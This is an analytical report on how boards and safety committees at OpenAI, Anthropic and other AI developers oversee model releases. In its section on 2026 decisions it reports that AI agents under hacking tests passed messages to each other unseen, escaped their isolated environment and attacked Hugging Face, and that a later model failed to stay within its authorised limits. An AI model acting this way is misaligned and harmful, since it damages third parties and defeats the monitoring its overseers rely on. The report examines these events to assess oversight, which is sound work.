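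The secrecy may have been necessary, but it left nobody outside the board ready to defend the decision. Microsoft said at first that its partnership with OpenAI would continue. By Sunday, investors were trying to get Altman back, as Mollman reported in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman* (2023). According to Robison (2023), Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her.

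More than 700 employees, nearly the whole company, threatened to resign. Sutskever signed their letter and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, so the outside directors lost the support of the insider who had made it possible.

The letter does not show that the 700 people who signed it thought Altman had been honest. Sarkariforms also includes testimony from a former employee named Campbell, who said she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to stop the company from disintegrating. Many employees had a financial stake in the company, and some probably signed to protect it. Others probably signed out of loyalty or because they expected everybody else to leave.

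In a November 2026 podcast, summarised in Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman attributed the support he received to having brought together people who shared a mission, and said it was not about him in particular. If he is right, the directors had a deeper problem, because staff who cared about the mission did not see the board as its defender.

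OpenAI's official account is based on a review that the law firm WilmerHale completed in March 2024. The review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). According to OpenAI's published summary, the lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

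The two accounts are closer than they look. Toner testified that OpenAI's original mission was "deeply related" to safety, Courthouse News reported. A director who can't believe what the chief executive says about safety reviews can't oversee safety, even if she doesn't object to any particular model. The board might therefore have had a good safety reason to replace Altman because it no longer trusted him, even if it didn't think anything he had released was dangerous.

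The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it was ruling on Musk's claims, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right. An expert witness, whom Piedmont Exedra identified as Schizer, said that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the nonprofit's mission, but he was answering questions that assumed Musk's version of the facts.

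When The Verge asked Toner in November 2026 whether she would vote the same way again, she said "of course" and added that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants different structures that involve more people and perspectives in decisions.

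### Whether the power to dismiss was enough

The 2023 board passed most tests of independence and had all the formal authority it needed, but it lacked influence by the bank regulators' old standard for effective challenge. Dismissing a chief executive works only if the staff will work for the next one, investors will keep funding the company, and somebody with technical skill will run it in the meantime. Altman's supporters could withdraw their labor, funding and technical skill within a weekend.

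Better information might have helped. The directors had gone without it for a long time, then received a great deal at once from a source they may have felt unable to name. If they had published three documented examples on the Friday, some staff might have hesitated, but Altman might also have sued them.

The directors also went straight to the most drastic measure. Karnofsky quotes a scheme from the investor Reid Hoffman in which a board gives its chief executive a green, yellow or red light. Green means that the board only advises, yellow that it has doubts, and red that it will replace the chief executive. Hoffman thinks that at yellow, directors should agree on a time limit and on what would resolve their doubts. OpenAI's board could, for example, have given Altman a month to hand over every safety review. But a warning would also have given him a month to organise against the directors,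 which they feared he would do.

A board in this position needs options between asking a question and firing the chief executive. It could, for example, delay one model for two weeks, which is much less likely than a firing to make 700 employees threaten to resign.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The new board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. That September it reorganised the committee under Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman left. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can obtain reports from managers and reverse their decisions.

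Managers still make the first decision about releasing a model. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has an internal Safety Advisory Group assess the model's risks and recommend safeguards. Stokel-Walker notes that Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, which the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and on many other occasions had delayed the model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

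The committee's formal requests were gatekeeping, while its requests for data were closer to challenge and apparently caused more delays. Both were much more than the 2023 board could manage, if its members' accounts are right.

But Kolter did not say which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the extra data showed. Two delays would suggest a strict committee if it had reviewed five proposals, but a fairly relaxed one if it had reviewed fifty. The absence of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays that caused them little inconvenience.

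### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of it, a stake that CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) valued at $130 billion. The foundation also holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors, and it can remove them as well. The article in The Conversation therefore confuses ownership with control when it argues that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

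The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities' assets, set conditions for allowing the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the corporation's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. Directors of other public benefit corporations must balance the two. The Attorney General can also take a dispute over the agreement to court, so enforcement does not depend on a shareholder with a large stake.

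This rule is only as strict as OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most tasks) "benefits all of humanity". According to the article in The Conversation, the mission statement in the company's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 included the word "safely", but the one in the 2024 filing did not. A director could argue that releasing a risky model early served the mission because a careless rival would otherwise get ahead.

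The meaning of "safety and security" is also unclear. Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier update that the definition includes everything the committee's members do in that role. The group's 2026 report says OpenAI has not publicly explained what else it covers. If a model gives teenagers harmful advice, for instance, managers could call it a matter of product quality and take revenue into account.

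The memorandum kept the committee within the nonprofit and required a contract to preserve the committee's "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. The committee can stop a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds, so it does not depend, as gatekeepers usually do, on criteria that managers helped to write.

The committee's right to information is weaker. Its chair may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and must receive whatever that board receives about safety. If managers tell the corporation's directors nothing about an incident, the chair won't learn of it this way. The committee can still ask for a report, but it has to know what to ask about.

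Staff could help the foundation's board oversee the corporation. The corporation must give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is needed, the foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any staff were dedicated to oversight. If there are none, the foundation has apparently left a valuable power unused. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the corporation "ensures safety".

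The main objection to the new structure is that the two boards share directors, including Taylor. At first, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. A foundation director who thought a release too hasty might have approved the plan for it a week earlier as a director of the corporation. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, but she also thinks directors with both roles will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

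The foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI. At the 2025 valuation, a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation $1.3 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. Directors are not allowed to consider this in a safety decision, but they would find it hard to forget.

### New directors in 2026

OpenAI added two directors to both boards in July 2026, as it prepared to list its shares. Asianet Newsable reported that they were David Vélez, chief executive of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of Bank of New York Mellon, who would chair the audit committee.

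Both men run companies that buy OpenAI's products, and Not For Private Gain argues that this may create conflicts of interest. They might still count as independent. A majority of the corporation's directors must have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the board decides who meets that standard. Even under the New York Stock Exchange's fixed test, a bank with $20 billion in revenue could spend up to $400 million a year with OpenAI and its chief executive could still count as independent. A customer may want the newest model as early as possible, although a bank also has good reasons to want one that behaves predictably.

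Paul Christiano's appointment in September was very different. Christiano is a well-known researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He joined the foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee. According to Stokel-Walker, he attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Christiano explained his decision in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and he wanted outsiders to judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

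Christiano has remained outspoken. In November, Constantin reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano wanted AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms "right now". His 10% estimate is more than twice the one he gave in September, if he meant the same thing by both. OpenAI's committee therefore has a member who understands the models and whose dissent is clearly sincere, rather than a role he agreed to play. There is no public information about what he has persuaded the committee to do.

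His appointment also affects whether the foundation meets a condition of the restructuring. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to have two directors who did not sit on the corporation's board, including the committee's chair. With Kolter and Christiano, it has two. California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter. Read literally, that might mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

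### Who decided what in 2026

The committee faced its hardest test in July 2026, before Christiano arrived. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain gives a detailed chronology, drawn largely from OpenAI's disclosures.

In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that supposedly isolated agents were leaving each other messages, but did not understand the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advised that stopping the tests "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face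 had disclosed the attack. The automated monitors that read models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation afterwards. The committee's authority covers the development and release of models, so the tests were within its remit. But no release was pending, so a committee that waited for proposals would have had nothing to review.

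The board could have asked whether any model had recently acted outside its limits. Even an honest answer in May might have sounded harmless, because the people who had seen the messages did not realise what they meant. A part-time director would have needed her own staff to investigate further.

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, then exposed a gap in the criteria. OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, but the existing framework set no safeguards for such a model. Not For Private Gain points out that the company had planned to update the framework before any model reached that level and had not done so. In August, OpenAI paused some of the work and promised new safeguards. AFP (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* that the release began on 3 September.

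Later that month, Reuters reported the opposite decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but dropped the plan after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits during tests.

| Decision | Who made it, as far as the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Two formal delays of unnamed models | The committee requested them, according to Kolter |
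| Continuing the hacking tests in June and July 2026 | Staff advised that they need not stop, and the committee's role is unknown |
| Pausing some work on GPT-6 Astra in August | The company announced it, and the committee's role is unknown |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra in September | Altman or his delegate under the framework, with no public record of the committee's approval |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September | The company, after internal tests, with no public record of who had the final say |

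The uncertainty about Astra is partly legal. An approval right suggests that the committee must say yes before a release. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last updated before the restructuring, leaves the decision to the chief executive unless someone overrules him. If the committee said nothing about Astra, an approval right would have blocked the release, but the framework would have allowed it. The contract that defines the committee's right would show which rule applies, but OpenAI has not published it.

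The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is equally hard to interpret. The committee may have refused to approve the model, or managers may have withdrawn it because they expected a refusal. Managers could also have made the same decision without any committee, after a summer of bad publicity.

### The letter from three dismissed employees

In October 2026, three people who had worked on safety at OpenAI complained to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after the company dismissed them. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang had helped lead work on the formal arguments that a model is safe, and Mikita Balesni had worked on testing models for hidden aims.

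The letter gives only their side, but it shows which accusations they thought they had to answer. They denied leaking information about new model designs to a news site. Korbak and Balesni said they believed their contacts with outside groups were part of their jobs and within the company's policies at the time. Wang said she had opened a sensitive email by accident because the IT department had not removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that she had reported it within minutes.

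It is unclear from this whether OpenAI treated them fairly, but the dismissals could have damaged oversight even if it did. Balesni wrote that he had discussed his work with directors as well as senior managers, so he was one of the few people who could tell the board about a problem without going through the chief executive. The three also said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

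They asked the company to let outside assessors work inside it, as Altman had promised in September, and to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. These requests would give the committee more ways of finding out what was happening, without requiring it to block a model.

According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In 2023, almost all the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. A committee that slowed a dangerous model in 2026 might find more support among employees, although they risk much less by signing a petition than by threatening to resign.

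### Outside assessors inside the company

OpenAI announced its programme of embedded assessors on 16 November. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their staff get access to some internal models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, and they may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI. A team of six will spend four months examining, among other things, whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes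 it independently. Apollo may disclose any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something.

Critics compared this with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the September promise an "overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

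OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

The restriction on conversations may be the most damaging one for the board. Employees saw the warnings before the Hugging Face attack but did not understand them. An assessor who could talk to them informally might have recognised the pattern. Employees will probably share fewer half-formed worries if the assessor has to notify OpenAI first. Directors would gain most if the assessors also briefed the committee privately and without redactions. The committee could then use the evidence even if OpenAI had good reasons to keep it from the public.

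### Gatekeeping and challenge at OpenAI

The events of 2023 show that independence and legal authority do not guarantee control. They are much weaker evidence about what would have worked. The directors lacked information, allies and any less drastic measure they were willing to use, all at once, so nobody can tell which lack mattered most.

The committee has since improved somewhat on all three. It can request reports, it has a member with deep technical knowledge, and it can delay one model without removing anyone. Kolter's account suggests that the committee's questions have changed managers' timetables more often than its formal requests have. That fits the case for a challenger board, but Kolter chairs the committee, and no one has published the questions or the answers.

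It is also unclear what would happen if the committee and Altman disagreed about something important. In 2023, the board had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but it lost most of its members when it tried. The committee has the right to halt a release, but there is no public record of it having to do so over Altman's open opposition.

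## Board powers over safety at Anthropic and other developers

A nonprofit controls who sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has given a similar power to a trust, while its founders control most other shareholder votes. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no such arrangement, and each is part of a company in which one or two founders dominate the voting. It is hard to tell from public documents whether directors at any of these last four must approve a risky release.

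### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October 2026 and went public on 19 November. It has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains what each class can vote on.

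| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

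Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. The trust's stock gives it no share of profits, so a delayed release would cost it nothing, whereas the OpenAI Foundation could lose billions. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The board has since grown to seven. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, giving trust-appointed directors a majority.

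The trust now chooses four directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that the public's shares carry only 49.9% of general votes, so the founders would outvote investors even if all the investors voted together. The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1%, so, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes, any four of the seven founders can control that vote.

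A majority of four to three leaves the trust's directors little room for disagreement. Suppose managers want to release a dangerous model, the three founder-elected directors support them, and each of the trust's four directors has an 80% chance of voting to stop it. If the four decide separately, the chance that all of them vote to stop it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If all seven directors were like the trust's four, any four votes would be enough, and the chance of stopping the release would be about 97%. Real directors influence one another, and a founder-elected director might also oppose the release, but on a closely divided board, managers would need to persuade only one of the trust's directors.

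The trust's value also depends on who the trustees are. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees: Stubbs, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A good governance body might be enough if the trustees choose directors who understand the models or know how to find people who do.

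The fifth seat has been empty since August, when the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee. But formal tests of independence are based on whether someone has worked for the company in the past three or five years, so they can't identify a trustee who hopes to work for it later. A rule barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave would address this, but it would also deter some good candidates. Stokel-Walker adds that the founders helped select the first trustees, which could help to preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

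### Who can overrule the trust

The trust cannot protect the public from decisions made by people who can abolish it. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard examine this problem in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a working paper from May 2026. They report that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can remove the trust's control through what the company calls a "failsafe" and they call a "kill switch". Neither the full terms nor the prospectus was public at the time.

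Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree. Both could be right, since founders and employees might agree easily in a crisis but rarely otherwise.

If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is better protected from outside investors than from the people it is meant to check. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff took the chief executive's side against the board. Anthropic's staff might do the same in a dispute over a release, and they could vote as well as threaten to resign. They might equally side with the trust, since many joined because they worry about AI. Employees who own shares would have money at stake either way.

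Once most of Anthropic's founders have left and their special share has disappeared, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This would slow a hostile takeover. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point, so its power may be greatest years from now, while many of the riskiest decisions may come sooner.

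Going public has allowed more of Anthropic's shareholders to sue directors for neglecting the mission, which could help to enforce it, though such a suit would still be hard to win. Before the sale, shareholders needed 2% of the stock to sue, which would be $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that The Standard reported. Now they need only $2 million worth, and many pension funds and wealthy individuals own that much of a large company's stock.

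### Who decides on a release at Anthropic

The trust cannot directly stop a release or dismiss the chief executive. If its directors refused to act, the trustees would have to replace them, and the new majority would then have to overrule or dismiss him. OpenAI's board tried something similar in 2023, but it did not have to replace directors first. The trustees could not easily complete this process in time to stop an imminent release. Kahn reports that they also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. This advice is probably how they affect most releases, if they affect them at all.

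Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities in its models. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that the board approved changes to the policy and received reports on models' abilities and safeguards. The trust also received the reports and was consulted on policy changes. Directors and trustees could therefore learn about a problem before a release, which OpenAI's directors in 2023 often did not. However, the policy gave neither group a vote on the release.

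Version 3 replaced that policy in February 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if safeguards fell short, and published its reasons at length. The change weakens the board's ability to stop a release, whoever signs off on it. In 2025, a director who thought the safeguards inadequate could object that going ahead would break the company's promise. In 2026 she would have to argue that the release was a bad idea, against managers who know more about the model than she does.

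The prospectus does not settle whether managers or the board make the final decision on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on this. Directors at any company have the general legal power to overrule managers, but they can use it only if they know about the decision in time.

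Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, which may help with this. Its members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan comes from the drug industry, which has to show regulators that a drug is safe before selling it, and that habit is useful when reviewing an AI release. But neither man is an AI researcher, so the committee will probably need its own technical advice to question a test report. There is no public record yet of whether the committee has delayed anything.

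Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. Guo and Masulis found that boards became stricter with chief executives after companies had to make their nominating committees independent. That finding may matter less at Anthropic, since the trust elects four directors regardless of what the committee recommends, but it matters if the trustees rely on the committee to suggest candidates.

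### Guardians who do too little or too much

Fried and Reiter call people like the trustees "self-appointed mission guardians". Investors fund the company but cannot replace the guardians, who decide how much profit to give up for the mission. In agency theory's terms, the guardians are agents without principals. Shareholders can judge a director by the company's profits, but no contract can reward a trustee for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure how much she has benefited it.

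Critics usually say that such guardians will do too little. The company needs investors' money and business partners' computing power, and it has to keep its founders and its employees, many of whom own shares. A guardian who blocks a profitable release upsets all these groups and gains nothing herself. Over the years she may come to accept releases she would once have opposed.

Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the company's "social mission". For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that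 Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel.

Several US states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor got involved, and lawsuits followed in two countries. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which left the directors who had wanted to end those sales without the power to stop them.

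Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board made the same kind of mistake in 2023. The directors failed to remove Sam Altman and nearly wiped out the investors, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. They believe Anthropic's kill switch makes such a disaster less likely, but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little, because they know they can lose their power.

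Two companies are not much evidence, however. Ben & Jerry's had this kind of board under Unilever for about 25 years, and OpenAI has had both investors and a nonprofit board for about seven. The two crises in those 32 company-years average one every 16 years, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 4 years to one every 130. The record is also biased towards failure, because hardly anyone outside would know if the Ben & Jerry's directors had talked Unilever out of a harmful plan.

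It is also too early to say that OpenAI's directors set back their own mission. The crisis drew regulators' attention to how the company was run, and OpenAI now has a safety committee with the legal right to halt a release. That committee might not exist if the 2023 board had not acted. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

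### The case for guardians

The best reason to have guardians is that everyone else with power over the company can profit from a dangerous release. Shareholders can gain on average from a release whose expected harm to other people is larger than the profit, as in the earlier example of a $20 billion developer. Directors elected by those shareholders have reason to approve the release, even if they are independent of managers.

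Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly argues that the law allows directors of a public benefit corporation to weigh the public's interests, but does not make them accountable to the public or give them an incentive to protect it. Trustees with no financial stake in the company at least have no financial reason to ignore those interests. But the trustees are not accountable to the public either, so the argument supports disinterested judgement more than democracy.

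Investors' losses are also a weaker objection at Anthropic than at Unilever. Anthropic warns buyers in its prospectus that it may give up opportunities for the sake of its mission, and that this may lower the value of their shares. Someone who thinks the trustees will be too cautious can pay less for the stock or buy something else, a choice that the hospital patients in a cyberattack did not have.

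Fried and Reiter agree that AI could threaten humanity and that governments have limited ability to regulate it, so guardians inside companies might be valuable. Their most serious objection is that if only one or two companies have guardians, rivals will take the opportunities those companies give up.

How much a delay helps depends on the danger. If a guarded company delays releasing a model for three months because it is very good at hacking, and a rival releases an equally capable one after a month, the public gains one month at most. If the danger is that this particular model tends to break out of its test environment, the rival's release does not recreate it, and the delay prevents all the harm the flaw would have caused. Guardians are therefore more useful for catching one company's mistakes than for holding back abilities that the whole industry is about to have.

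Guardians might also avoid both of the failures that Fried and Reiter describe if they had milder powers. At Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI, the directors acted all at once, in public, over a decision that the other side could not ignore. A right to order four more weeks of testing would hurt investors less than an attempt to fire the chief executive, and guardians would be more likely to use it.

### Founder control at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

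Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is part of Alphabet and has no separate board with power over releases. Its founders spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had failed. The laboratory has described two internal safety councils, but its own executives lead them. Its safety policy mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, so outsiders cannot tell whether Alphabet's directors see decisions about models. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

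At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and holds about 60% of the votes. The company's safety policy commits it to stop developing a model only if safeguards fail and the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta could therefore continue if a rival's model were already as dangerous. A leadership team of managers makes decisions under the policy.

SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that SpaceX's recent share sale concentrated power with him. Under xAI's August 2025 policy, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". It is unclear who would judge whether risks meet that standard, and "may" does not require anyone to act.

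Formal independence means much less at founder-controlled companies like these. A director who has never worked at the company, owns few shares and has no friends among its managers would pass every stock exchange test of independence. But if she thinks a model needs another month of testing, she has to persuade a chief executive who can vote her off the board.

She can still put her objection in the minutes, vote against the release, or resign and explain why, and a founder may prefer a month's delay to the headlines. She also has the same legal duties as any other director. But each objection uses up some of her goodwill with the founder, so she will probably object only in the worst cases.

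Other shareholders can do little to support a director who opposes a controlling founder. If the founder has 60% of the votes, a proposal that every other shareholder supports still loses by 60 to 40. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years and the company resisted them, according to The Straits Times. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. An independent board that the founder could not replace might have taken the warnings more seriously, though companies without a controlling founder have ignored activists too.

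Founder control can make it easier for a company to be careful, because a chief executive who cannot lose his job over a bad quarter is free to delay a model at shareholders' expense. But the decision then depends on what he wants and on whether anyone tells him he is wrong. Anthropic spreads this power more widely than Meta does. Its chief executive needs three other founders to agree before he can use the founders' 50.1%, and even then they cannot use it to remove the trust's four directors. However, the seven founders have worked together for years and two are siblings, so they may rarely disagree. They have promised 80% of their equity to charity, which should weaken their financial motive to release models hastily, but not their desire to beat competitors.

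### A rating of 12 companies' safety policies

SaferAI's study, first published in December 2025, compares what 12 companies have promised. The researchers took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company's published safety policy from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three areas, then two more checked the scores for consistency. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", scored lower than firm ones.

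The median company scored 18% overall, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal by adopting practices that others already used. The gap was wider in governance, where the median was 20% and the best practices combined would have scored 75%.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board |
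|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% | 0% |

Only three of the twelve companies scored above 10% for a board committee that oversees risk. OpenAI scored 90% because its committee can demand reports and review managers' decisions, which the board can reverse. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90% because its board or a risk committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scored 25% because its board approved the policy and received reports but had no designated risk committee.

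Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for having a procedure for deciding on a release, so the usual omission was a role for anyone other than managers. Seven, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit, so even a strong board committee may have no staff of its own to check what managers report.

Naver's results show why a board committee is not enough. Its policy gives directors the final say, but it scored 0% for security measures against model theft and 7% for analysing risk. A board that has a veto but no clear criteria has to decide each case on what managers tell it. Naver may do much more than it has written down.

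The researchers acknowledge that they scored documents, not conduct, so a careful company that publishes little can score worse than a careless one that writes well. In 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, although it had promised to publish them. The scores also reflect whether a practice exists, not whether it works. The explanations of the board scores cover what the committee can do but not whether its members are independent, so a committee of the chief executive's friends might have scored as well as an independent one.

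Scoring also involves judgement. This study puts Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while another group, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and set up a board committee for safety and risk, so it might score higher on that criterion today and lower on its commitment to pause. Between February and August 2025, xAI weakened its policy by dropping a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards and replacing "would" with "may" in several places, without explaining why. If boards had to approve such changes publicly and give reasons, companies would find it harder to weaken a promise just before a launch.

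### What regulators and the White House ask of boards

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter asks developers to assign clear responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks. They can assign it to the board in its supervisory role, for instance through a risk or audit committee, or to "another suitable independent body". Whichever body is responsible should also receive assurance that the company's risk management is adequate.

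The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for board-level oversight but does not require a majority of independent directors or say how independent a board committee must be. A founder-controlled company could comply with a committee the founder chose. Signing the code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

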